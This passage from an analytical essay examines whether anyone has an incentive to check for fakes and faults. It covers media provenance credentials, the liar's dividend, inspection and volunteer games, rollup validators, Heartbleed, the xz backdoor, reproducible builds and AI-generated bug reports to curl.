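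Better hardware and the power to revoke certificates make such attacks harder. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence results, and that such devices need a secure area built into the hardware. Apple can revoke all the pictures from an iPhone sensor if they drift too far from what the sensor should physically produce. But Apple keeps how this fraud check works secret so that forgers can't study it, so outside checkers have to trust its results.

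### Accurate credentials on a misleading picture

Even if a camera works properly and its signing key is secure, the photographer chooses what to put in the frame and can stage the scene. The C2PA standard does not present its credentials as proof of truth, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that some of the standard's promoters have overstated what the credentials show, and warns that policymakers and the public may trust the signatures too much.

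Credentials can still expose one common deception that involves no editing, in which someone posts a real photograph of a 2019 flood and claims it shows yesterday's. If the camera's signed record survives, a checker can read the date from it.

A signer can't later deny issuing a file, so a ministry that signs a deceptive video also has more to lose than an anonymous account. This helps with the fifth premise, that the faker loses more than the fake gains. But this accountability conflicts with privacy. Apple's shared signature hides who took a picture, which protects both a whistleblower and someone who photographs a staged scene.

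### Real recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn how easy it is to fake a video, a politician caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call this benefit to the politician the *liar's dividend*. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants a video. Some participants then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story or video as fake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

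After a written report, the two replies raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively across the experiments. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read one. After a video, calling it a deepfake made no clear difference in three of four tests. In the other, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

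Some of the gain from claiming fakery may have little to do with deepfakes, because Schiff and colleagues could show only that it worked better than apologising, not that it worked better than a plain denial. The reassuring result for video is four years old, and AI-generated video is far more convincing now.

If a politician calls a genuine video fake, a signed original gives his accusers a strong reply. But politicians gained the most support from calling a story fake when it was a written report, where there may be no recording to sign. It also isn't clear that people backed the politician because they doubted the story. Belief fell in only one experiment, from 44% to about 35%, when people were asked more directly whether he had made the remark. A signature won't win back people who believe the story and support him anyway. In one experiment, a simple fact-check that rejected his claim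 removed the gain in support, though that gain was already small.

Signing could make genuine recordings that lack a signature harder to believe. Once the public expects credentials, a politician can ask why a bystander's video has none. Microsoft also warns of attacks that make authentic content look synthetic. For example, someone might run a real photograph through an AI editor that changes almost nothing, then point to the AI entry in its credentials as proof that the picture is fake.

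Pfefferkorn, in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, agrees with the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci that many people who share fakes don't care whether they're real, so long as they confirm what those people already believe. In 2025, Senator Mike Lee posted a clearly fake resignation letter from Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve. Two weeks later, the television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The video carried a prominent AI label, so a better signature would not have helped him. Still, both men deleted their posts, and Lee said he hadn't known whether the letter was real, so being caught does seem to have embarrassed them.

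### Which fakes a signature check settles

A signature check works best against impersonation of a known signer, and much less well against most other fakes.

| The fake | What a signature check can do |
|---|---|
| An announcement the ministry never made | Settle the matter, if the ministry signs everything it releases |
| An altered copy of a signed speech | Settle the matter, by comparison with the original |
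| An old photograph passed off as new | Settle the matter, if the camera's signed record survives |
| A "leaked" recording of a private conversation | Nothing, because there is no original to compare |
| A staged scene or filmed screen, shot with a signing camera | Confirm which camera or company signed it, and so perhaps mislead |
| A false statement that the ministry did sign | Confirm who is responsible, but not expose the falsehood |

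The forged speech that a million people saw belongs in the second row, and the doctored video of Rajnath Singh would too if his ministry had signed the original. A forger who knows that checkers will compare speeches with signed originals can simply present the next fake as a secret recording.

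## Whether anyone has a reason to check

Somebody has to take about ten minutes to compare the forged speech with the signed original, and it may not be safe to assume that somebody will, even among a million viewers. Economists have studied much the same assumption for almost fifty years, and their findings are not very encouraging. They started with consumer markets, where it is possible to count the people who check.

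### The informed minority

Hardly anyone reads the standard contract that comes with a loan, a car or software. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that buyers can still get fair terms. Some buyers do compare contracts, and sellers want their business. A seller who could identify these buyers might offer fair terms only to them. But in a mass market it usually costs too much to tell careful buyers from careless ones, or to draft a separate contract for each group, so the seller offers everyone the terms that the careful buyers insist on.

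This argument, the *informed-minority hypothesis*, requires careless buyers to want much the same terms as careful ones. Schwartz and Wilde thought this was a safe assumption because they knew of no evidence against it. The argument also requires enough careful buyers, and Schwartz and Wilde complained that lawmakers were guessing how many were enough. In the debate over a US law on disclosing interest rates, a senator claimed that 10% of borrowers could police the market, and a national commission wanted between a third and a half of them to know the rates, but neither justified the figure.

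In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues (2009) found that half of those who opened a retail company's licence left within 29 seconds, though reading an average licence in full would have taken eight to ten minutes. Shoppers weren't relying on other people's reading either. In about 148,500 visits, only three shoppers went to an outside site for information about licence terms.

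If only one or two shoppers in 1,000 read the contract, a seller may have little reason to offer fairer terms. Suppose 1,000 shoppers are ready to buy a program for $100, each copy costs almost nothing to produce, and fairer terms would cost the seller $20 per customer, or $20,000 in total. Each shopper who reads the contract and leaves because of harsh terms costs the seller $100, so the seller gains from offering fairer terms only if more than 200 would leave. If two would leave, the seller loses $200 by keeping the harsh terms and saves $20,000. The $20 figure comes from the 2009 version, which estimated that a year of maintenance and support, one of the more valuable terms in a software licence, costs about a fifth of the price.

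Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided, so their checking did not penalise sellers for such terms.

Bakos and colleagues cite earlier work by Marotta-Wurgler on 647 software licences. Nearly all of them gave buyers less than the law's default rules would, but many were not as harsh as the law allows. Something may be restraining the sellers, perhaps concern for reputation, but the count rules out readers as the cause, at least in this market.

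The reporter's one large advantage over a careful shopper is that she can publish what she finds, so a single check may be enough. When a shopper quietly declines to buy, the seller loses only one sale, so it takes hundreds like her to change a contract.

### Customers who complain afterwards

Arbel and Shapira (2019), in *Consumer Activism*, think that consumers discipline sellers through publicity. They accept that almost nobody reads contracts. Instead they credit the "nudnik", from a Yiddish word for a pest, who feels cheated after buying something and keeps complaining. In 2014 Ben Edelman, a professor at Harvard Business School, found that a restaurant had overcharged him by $4 for a takeaway meal. He demanded $12, reported the restaurant to the regulator and was mocked when the correspondence leaked. Five years later, Arbel and Shapira had the same order priced again, and the bill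 matched the online menu exactly. In 2011 Molly Katchpole, a 22-year-old customer of Bank of America, started a petition against a new $5 charge on debit cards. It drew more than 300,000 signatures, and the bank dropped the charge.

Nudniks are rare too, though less rare than people who read contracts. In a 2006 survey of shoppers that Arbel and Shapira cite, 6% of those who had a problem told the company about it. For most people, complaining isn't worth the time. Nudniks complain anyway, out of a sense of justice or sometimes spite, so making it harder to complain deters them less than it would deter a shopper looking for the best deal.

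Sellers can respond by treating these customers differently. In *Theory of the Nudnik* (2020), Arbel and Shapira warn that companies can use customer data to predict who will make trouble, then refuse to sell to them or buy them off before they complain. Schwartz and Wilde's argument depended on sellers not knowing which customers would complain. A seller who does know has no need to treat the others well. For much the same reason, WhatsApp hides from its server which users get key warnings.

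Furth-Matzkin (2021), in *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism*, adds that the people sellers buy off tend to be wealthier than other customers. In one survey of 1,215 American consumers, those who acted on a bad experience were younger, better educated and richer than those who did nothing. Treating complainers better can therefore shift money from poorer customers to richer ones.

Complaints, like Congress's fire alarms, work only when someone notices the harm. Edelman could see the overcharge on his bill, but a forged video goes unchallenged unless the person it depicts complains or someone looks for forgeries.

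### The inspection game

Most people who check for faking need a reason to, and the strength of that reason depends on how much faking there is to find. Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*. This work began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

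The simplest model has one faker and one checker. The checker loses *c* whenever she checks and gains a reward *b* if she catches a fake. The faker gains *g* from a fake if the checker doesn't check it and loses *L* if she does.

No fixed habit can last. If the faker never fakes, checking is a waste of effort, so the checker stops. Once she stops, he can fake without being caught, so he starts. Checking is then worthwhile again, so she resumes, and he stops faking. The only resting point, or *equilibrium*, is for both to act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing course.

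Suppose he fakes a share *q* of the time. A check then earns her *qb* on average and costs *c*, so she is indifferent between checking and not checking when

*q* = *c* / *b*

Suppose she checks a share *p* of the time. A fake then brings him (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average, and he is indifferent when

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*)

This *p* is the faker's break-even point given earlier, for the case where the fake is exposed before it has earned anything. In the inspection game, the chance of exposure settles at exactly this value, because any more checking would drive out the fakes, and catching fakes is what makes checking worthwhile.

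Oddly, then, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce faking. Suppose a check costs 1% of the reward for a catch, and an undetected fake is worth 10 to the faker. With a penalty of 90, the checker checks 10 / (10 + 90) = 10% of the time, and the faker fakes 1% of the time. If a legislature raises the penalty to 990, checking falls to 10 / (10 + 990) = 1%, but faking stays at 1%. With fewer checks, the share of occasions on which a fake gets through rises slightly, from 0.9% to 0.99%.

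Making checks cheaper or raising the reward for catching a fake does reduce faking. If signed originals and free software halve the cost of a check, faking in this example falls to 0.5%.

Theorists have argued for decades over how seriously to take this result. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls it a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, and re-examines it with an evolutionary model of finite populations. The result depends on the checker deciding case by case. If she can instead publicly bind herself to checking 11% of items, and the penalty is 90, a fake loses money on average (0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1), so the faker stops. With a penalty of 990, binding herself to check 1.1% would be enough. Harsh penalties then become useful again, because they let her deter fakers with a tenth of the checking.

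A verifier who announces a checking rate high enough to deter faking catches nobody and earns no rewards, so someone has to pay her for checks that find nothing. Paying her only for catches would tempt her to announce too low a rate. If she announced 9%, faking would be profitable, so the faker would fake every time and she would collect a reward on 9% of all items. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version of the game in which the inspector moves first, and reaches the similarly awkward result in its title.

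### The volunteer's dilemma

A viral video has a million potential checkers, and any one of them could verify it for all the rest. Having so many should make verification more likely, but it also gives each person an excuse to leave the work to someone else.

Suppose *N* people would each gain *v* if anyone checked, and checking costs *c*, which is less than *v*. Someone who checks ends up with *v* − *c* for certain. Someone who doesn't gets *v* for free, unless nobody else checks either, in which case she gets nothing. She is indifferent when the chance that all the others stay idle equals *c*/*v*. If everyone stays idle with the same probability *x*, that means *x*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*v*. The chance that nobody at all checks is *x*^*N*, or

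(*c*/*v*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

This is the *volunteer's dilemma*. The table shows what happens when a check costs a tenth of what each person gains from it.

| Potential checkers | Chance that each one checks | Checkers on average | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00023% | 2.3 | 10% |

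When one person in a thousand checks regardless of audience size, a larger audience makes exposure more likely. Here each person is less likely to check as the audience grows, and this slightly outweighs the increase in the number of people who could check. The fake is ten times as likely to go undetected with a million viewers as with two.

Even so, a 90% chance that someone checks would support the claim about the reporter, but that figure assumes that *c* is only a tenth of *v*. An ordinary viewer gains very little from learning that one speech by a minister was forged, probably less than ten minutes of her time is worth. Once *c* exceeds *v*, no selfish person checks, however many people are watching. The minister has far more at stake and would check even if nobody else did.

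The formula also assumes that people can't coordinate, but newsrooms could agree that one of them will check ministers' speeches. That newsroom would know that any fake it ignored would go unchecked, and the others could safely leave the work to it.

### Optimistic rollups

Some blockchain systems depend on a single honest checker. A *blockchain* is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run programs as well as record payments. It is slow because so many computers repeat the same work. A *rollup* is faster because it does the calculations elsewhere and posts the data and results to the main chain. An *optimistic* rollup accepts each result unless somebody objects.

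Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. An operator collects a batch of transactions, calculates the outcome and posts it, along with a deposit.
2. Other computers, the *validators*, can repeat the calculation. They usually have seven days.
3. A validator that finds an error puts down its own deposit and challenges the result, and the main chain settles the dispute. If the challenge is right, the operator loses the deposit and the validator receives part of it. If the challenge is wrong, the validator loses its own.
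4. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final and users can withdraw their money.

This design guarantees nearly everything that is in doubt with the forged speech. The calculation has one right answer, every validator can see the same data, and the main chain automatically punishes a proven cheat. But the design does not guarantee that anyone will repeat the calculation. If the threat of a challenge keeps the operator honest, validators find no errors and earn no rewards, so they have no reason to keep checking. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. In 2023 Landis thought it was not yet a practical problem, because the leading rollups had not opened the operator's role to outsiders.

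In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023), Mamageishvili and Felten of Offchain Labs, which develops the rollup Arbitrum, calculated how large the problem could be. Their basic model is an inspection game in which a validator wins the operator's deposit if it catches a fraud and loses its own if it misses one. In their example, a check costs $1, a successful fraud could steal $1 billion from the rollup, the operator's deposit is $1 million and the validator's is $100,000.

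With one validator, the operator makes a false claim about 0.9 times in a million rounds. The validator checks 99.9% of the time, so it misses one false claim in a thousand, and about one round in a billion ends in a successful theft. The risk is so small because a check that costs $1 can earn $1 million, a return that no fact-checker gets.

A larger deposit from the operator does less than one might expect. By their formulas, raising it from $1 million to $100 million would make false claims about 90 times rarer, since the deposit is also the validator's reward. But the validator would then check only 91% of the time and miss 9% of false claims instead of 0.1%. The two effects cancel, and the chance of a successful theft stays exactly where it was. (At deposits in between it is slightly higher.)

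More validators make the system less safe. With twelve, each checks about 44% of the time. The chance that at least one of them checks is still 99.9%, but false claims become almost six times as common, and so do successful thefts. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a summary for Arbitrum's research forum, explains that validators compete for shares of the same deposit. Each gains less from catching a false claim, so fraud has to be more common for checking to be worthwhile. Volunteers with no deposit at stake may not help either. If a rollup has one validator with a deposit and one outsider who is free to challenge, the outsider never checks in the model, because the validator with the deposit usually challenges first.

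### Paying for checks, proving them and planting errors

One remedy is to pay validators for checking even when they find no error, but they must prove that they did the work. Otherwise, a lazy validator could report no errors without checking and collect the same fee.

Mamageishvili and Felten propose a way to give validators a reason to check. Before revealing the answer, the operator publishes the inputs and a random challenge. Each validator calculates the answer, combines it with the challenge and its own secret key, and hashes the result. If the hash falls below a set number, the validator must post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent. A validator can't tell which to do without knowing the answer. Afterwards the operator can expose any validator that posted or stayed silent when it shouldn't have, and that validator loses its deposit.

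Suppose a check costs $1, a correct message earns $20, the deposit is $980 and the cost of posting is negligible. If a validator has to post in a share *k* of rounds, checking earns it an average of 20*k* − 1 dollars per round, while staying idle loses it 980*k* dollars. Checking is better when *k* exceeds 1/1,000, but at that rate the validator would still lose money by taking part. To break even, it must post and receive $20 in at least 5% of rounds. The rollup therefore ends up paying each validator at least the full cost of every check.

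The scheme assumes that each item has a single computable answer, which a photograph of a disputed event may not have. It shows that a validator knew the answer, but the validator might have got it from another validator, in which case the two made only one check.

The system itself could also check a random sample of results. Landis calculates that the fraction it must check is again *g* / (*g* + *L*). If a fraud could steal 24 times the operator's deposit, as in one of his examples, the system would have to check 96% of results. Sampling saves much more work when the penalty is large compared with the gain.

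Planted errors address the dilemma more directly by ensuring there is always something to find. In the earlier example, where a check costs 1% of the reward for a catch, suppose the system's designer secretly plants errors in 2% of items and pays the usual reward for spotting them. A check now earns twice its cost on average, even if nobody else is faking. The checker therefore checks everything, and faking is no longer profitable. The designer spends twice as much per item on rewards for planted errors as a check costs, but only someone who actually checks can collect them.

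In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) tested this idea in a model of blockchains whose members vote on each new block of transactions. Some members are faulty or malicious, some always follow the rules, and some are selfish. Under the standard rules, the only outcome that stayed stable as the mix of members varied was that selfish members skipped checking and relied on the others. Fines for breaking the rules made honest checking stable against small changes in the mix. Adding planted errors to the fines made it stable for any mix in which the numbers of faulty and selfish members stayed below certain limits.

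Planting errors only works if checkers can't tell them from ordinary items without checking. Landis fears that only the rollup foundation's own computers would plant them, so validators might check those computers' results and ignore everyone else's. Someone also has to pay for the deposits forfeited over planted errors. The designer must be able to withdraw any error that everybody misses. A rollup can do this, but a newspaper that planted false stories to keep its readers alert would mislead most of them.

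Landis also suggests hiding small prizes, or "Easter eggs", that a validator finds only by checking properly. An egg is not an error, so missing one harms nobody. The software company PC Pitstop once tried something similar with human readers. Its licence included a clause offering a reward to a limited number of people who read that far and got in touch. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) reports that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000. (Schwartz co-authored the informed-minority argument, but Arbel and Shapira conclude that he no longer seems to believe anyone reads contracts.) The prize was worth far more than the few minutes of reading, but presumably hardly anyone knew about it, and a hidden reward encourages checking only if people know it exists.

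### People who check anyway

All these models predict what selfish people would do, but plenty of checking happens for other reasons. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than their formulas suggest, because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation. Landis notes that frequent users of a rollup may run a validator to protect their own transactions. Nudniks pursue $4 overcharges, and volunteers review open-source code and write Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts.

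Altruists can still make little difference, because other people check less when they know that someone conscientious is checking. Suppose one altruist, known to check half of all videos, joins the million viewers in the volunteer's dilemma. Each of the others is willing to check only if there is at least a 10% chance that nobody else will. They therefore check less until that chance is back at 10%, and the altruist changes almost nothing. If the altruist instead checks 95% of videos, the others stop checking entirely, and the chance that nobody checks falls to 5%. That is an improvement, but everyone then depends on one person, who may fall ill or never come across the video.

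This calculation applies only if the other viewers might otherwise have checked. If checking was never worth the effort to them, they can't check any less in response to the altruist, so whatever the altruist does is a pure gain.

Professional duty is a different exception to the models. A salaried reporter or auditor earns the same whether or not she finds a fake, so a year without finding one doesn't discourage her from checking. Her employer can also commit in advance to a rate of checking and hold her to it, which is what stops faking in the inspection game. But the employer has to keep paying. If a newspaper's verification desk deters forgers, it will have few discoveries to show for its budget, and an editor looking for savings may conclude that the paper can do without it.

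## Open-source code: open to everyone, read by whom

Many open-source projects have no paid checkers. Their programmers publish the *source code*, the text from which a computer builds the program, and anyone may search it for faults, but nobody has to. Banks, phone makers and governments run these programs, and most of them rely on someone else having checked the code.

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for this arrangement in *Release Early, Release Often*. People usually quote the short form, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. His full version makes the slightly weaker claim that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

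Raymond's best argument depends more on the variety of users than on their number. Each user stresses the program in a different way and brings different skills and tools, so a fault that baffles the program's author may be easy for one stranger in a thousand. Contributors also select themselves, since anyone who sends in a plausible fix has cared enough to learn how the program works. They hardly need to coordinate, so many can search at once. The formula for exposure gives its best results when there are many independent checkers, and these contributors come close to that.

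But most of the "eyeballs" Raymond credited with finding bugs belonged to users who saw the software go wrong. A security hole usually causes no trouble in ordinary use, so a million satisfied users may add no checkers. Finding one depends on how many people read or test the code with an attack in mind and know enough to recognise the fault. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

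### Heartbleed

Many websites encrypt their connections with OpenSSL, a library of ready-made code that other programs use. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and states the message's length, and the other machine sends the message back.

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote this feature, forgot to make the software compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send four letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the four letters followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, such as passwords or the server's private key. Seggelmann told The Register (2014) that it was "a really simple mistake".

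The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, two years and a week after its release. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that by then the flaw affected between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites.

Very few people looked after all this. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, described its finances in a 2014 post that Zeus News reproduces. Donations usually came to about $2,000 a year, and only one team member had no other regular job. Companies also paid for contract work, but no one had time to work on about $100,000 of signed contracts. Nearly all the contracts were for particular products, such as a new feature, and did not cover reviewing the existing code.

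Schneier and Marquess give different explanations for why the bug lasted so long. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) says that thousands of large companies used the code for free and none took the time to review it after its release. Marquess thinks that people did look. The OpenSSL team reviewed the change before accepting it, and academics who studied the library in detail had published other flaws in it. Finding this one would have made the reputation of any of them. Schneier's explanation implies that OpenSSL needed more readers, while Marquess's implies that it had some capable and well-motivated readers who still missed a simple mistake among hundreds of thousands of lines.

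The second discovery fits Marquess's account better. On 2 April, before Mehta's finding was public, the security company Codenomicon independently found the bug within days through testing, after people reading the code had missed it for two years. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* reports that Codenomicon's engineers were extending their own testing software, and one of them noticed something wrong when he added support for heartbeats.

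Heartbleed shows that the premise "someone checks" needs a stronger wording, since a check protects nobody if the checker can't spot the fault. The bug was an accident, so it isn't evidence about deterrence. Afterwards, according to OpenSSL (2023), an initiative of the Linux Foundation paid for a security audit and for two people to work on the library full time for three years, though Marquess had asked for at least six.

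### The xz backdoor

Ten years later, somebody deliberately put a security hole in xz, a set of open-source tools for compressing files that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox reconstructed how they did it in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin harmless improvements in October 2021. In the spring of 2022 other strangers began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. One of the strangers told him to be "aware of your own limits" and hand the project over. These strangers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the people were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 was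 publishing the releases.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor in two parts. The larger part, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing, went into the public *repository*, where anyone can read the project's code. These files did nothing on their own. The smaller part was a build script with a few extra commands that unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the finished library. Jia Tan put that script only into the release file, the package that Linux distributions such as Debian download and build from. Release files often contain scripts that the repository lacks, so this one aroused no suspicion.

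Somebody who read every line of the repository would therefore never have seen the script that started the attack. The third premise, that the checker sees what everyone else gets, was false here. The script also did nothing unless someone was building a package for Debian or a similar distribution. On those systems SSH, the program for logging in to a machine remotely, indirectly loads part of xz, and the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on the machine without logging in.

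Andres Freund, a software engineer who worked on the database PostgreSQL, uncovered the xz backdoor in March 2024. Posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, he explained that he had been running small speed tests, and wanted little else running on the machine, when he saw SSH using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed at once. Popular versions of the story say instead that he noticed a slow login. He traced the processor time to the xz library, and then remembered an odd error message from some weeks before. When he timed a failed login, it took 0.807 seconds with the new library and 0.299 with the old. Freund (2024) wrote "I am *not* a security researcher" in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the attack public 34 days after the release.

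The discovery may show that the system works, or it may have been luck. The podcast notes to Oxide's *Discovering the XZ Backdoor with Andres Freund* (2024) credit Freund's habit of digging into details with having "saved us all". Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, calls it luck and infers that similar operations have succeeded unnoticed. Freund himself said it "really required a lot of coincidences".

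Luck may not fully explain the discovery. The bad versions had reached mostly test editions of the Linux distributions, and more users would have meant more chances of discovery. If one user in a million would have investigated the delay, the chance that somebody does is 9.5% with 100,000 affected machines and 99.995% with ten million. The attack also faced an obstacle besides Freund. Cox notes that on 5 March the developers of systemd, the component that connected SSH to xz, accepted a change that would have cut the connection, only to reduce what their software loaded.

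On the other hand, ten million affected machines would have been a catastrophe, even if someone had eventually noticed. The attacker was also removing signs of the backdoor. When it began causing memory errors in distributions related to Red Hat on 4 March, Jia Tan gave a false explanation and released a corrected version within five days. Jia Tan might have removed the delay too.

Schneier's inference depends on how likely such attacks are to be discovered. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being found, we would expect about one discovery from ten attempts. If the chance is nine in ten, there may well have been no other attacks. We can't tell from one discovery which figure is closer to the truth, though Freund's account of it makes the low one more believable.

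Either way, the discovery protected people by getting the code corrected. The attacker lost more than two years of work and several invented names, none of which had a reputation outside the project. Schneier suspects a patient government, which could absorb that loss and try again.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

Almost nobody who uses open-source software builds it from the source. They install a *binary*, the finished program, which somebody else has built, and a binary is very hard to read. An attacker who controlled the building machine could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. *Reproducible builds* let outsiders check for this. In Debian, the procedure is roughly as follows:

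1. Debian's machine builds the program from its source and publishes it, with a file recording the tools and versions it used.
2. A *rebuilder*, ideally someone with no ties to Debian, fetches the same source and uses the file to recreate the same conditions.
3. The rebuilder's machine builds the program again.
4. Software compares the hash of the result with that of the copy that Debian distributes.
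5. The rebuilder publishes a signed statement of the result, which other people's computers can look up.

A few rebuilders can vouch for a program in this way to millions of users, who don't need to understand any of it. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) announced a tool that automates the checking. The user lists the rebuilders she trusts and sets how many must agree, for example two out of three, before her computer will install anything. With that setting, an attacker would have to compromise two rebuilders as well as Debian's machine to get her computer to install a doctored program.

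Unlike reading code, rebuilding it takes machine time and hardly any expertise, and comparing the results gives a definite answer. Making honest builds match is difficult because many programs record the time or folder in which they were built, which changes the hash. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reports that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release.

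Even the remaining 2.8% make alarms easy to ignore. Suppose one package in 10,000 carries a backdoor that a rebuild would expose. If 2.8% of honest packages also fail to match, only about 0.4% of mismatches indicate a backdoor. If only one honest package in 10,000 failed to match, about half of them would. The documentation for kpcyrd's rebuilding software, *rebuilderd*, warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an inconsistent build than from an attack.

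Debian has started to close this gap. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, reports that in May 2026 Debian's release team began to block new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Python packages, on which much AI software depends, are further behind. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases in which two rebuilding tools exactly matched only 15.4% and 19.1% of the packages they rebuilt. A looser comparison, which ignores harmless differences, accepted most of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source.

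A matching hash shows that the binary came from the stated source. It is no evidence that the source is safe, as Levsen also notes about insecure software. Every rebuilder would have reproduced Heartbleed exactly. They would probably have reproduced the xz backdoor too, since Debian's source package included the doctored release file. According to a paper described by Reproducible Builds, rebuilders who use the same compromised build tools may also reproduce the damage.

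To catch something like xz, a checker would have to compare the release file with the repository. This is laborious because honest releases also differ from their repositories. Li and colleagues, whose work appears in the project's July report, tried it on 2,984 popular Python packages. Matching by version label worked for 85% of them but left more than 10 million code changes to examine for the rest. Their own method, which matches file contents, cut the total to under 65,000.

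In May 2026 Levsen counted about five rebuilders for Arch Linux, one for Fedora, and five or six for Debian. An earlier copy of the Debian Wiki's public list, *puclic/known rebuilderd instances*, had four entries with a public address, one of them run by Levsen's own project. He asked his audience for more rebuilders, saying "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

Five rebuilders are probably enough if they are independent, but most of them run the same rebuilding software, so a flaw in it could make them all wrong at once. Even so, a second rebuilder helps. In May 2026 a volunteer noticed that Arch's rebuilder had passed the program grep while his own had failed it. The build was downloading translations from the internet, and those had changed in the meantime.

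### AI-written bug reports

Rebuilders can't find honest mistakes in the source; until recently, finding them took experts, who are scarce. AI systems have changed this very quickly. One example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what happens to the security reports he receives.

The first effect was harmful. During 2025, people sent curl many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025) compared them to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports of genuine flaws on 1 February 2026, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*.

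Rewards tempt people to report problems they haven't found, an effect the inspection game leaves out. A rollup validator that does this loses its deposit, but someone who sent curl an invented flaw lost nothing, and the maintainers spent hours disproving it.

Even then, AI tools were finding real flaws. In a talk around the time the rewards ended, Stenberg said that they sometimes caught things other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). He writes that by spring the invented reports had practically disappeared. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better AI models probably did more, because the number of reports went up. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher" than ever before. He was working more than ever, and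 his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

A good report still needs a person to judge it. Of one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg's team confirmed 11%, or five, as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the very hole it warned about. Somebody therefore had to work through nine findings for each vulnerability. The reports are also long, often hundreds of lines. If each takes three hours, that is 27 hours of skilled work per vulnerability, before anyone starts on the repair. (The 36 ordinary bugs were worth knowing about too.)

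For curl, the bottleneck seems to have moved from finding bugs to handling the reports. Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than understanding it, but in 2026 Stenberg has more findings than he can comfortably deal with. His team is in the position of the single editor every checker reports to, so having more people run AI systems over the code won't help if the team can't get to their findings. Stenberg says the team can't simply ignore reports, partly because some members sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases.

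So far they have kept up. Curl planned to release fixes for 22 vulnerabilities on 14 October 2026, but moved the release a few weeks earlier because one of them was serious, as Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Delay has become riskier, though, because if one person's AI system can find a flaw, another person's presumably can too, and that second person may not report it.

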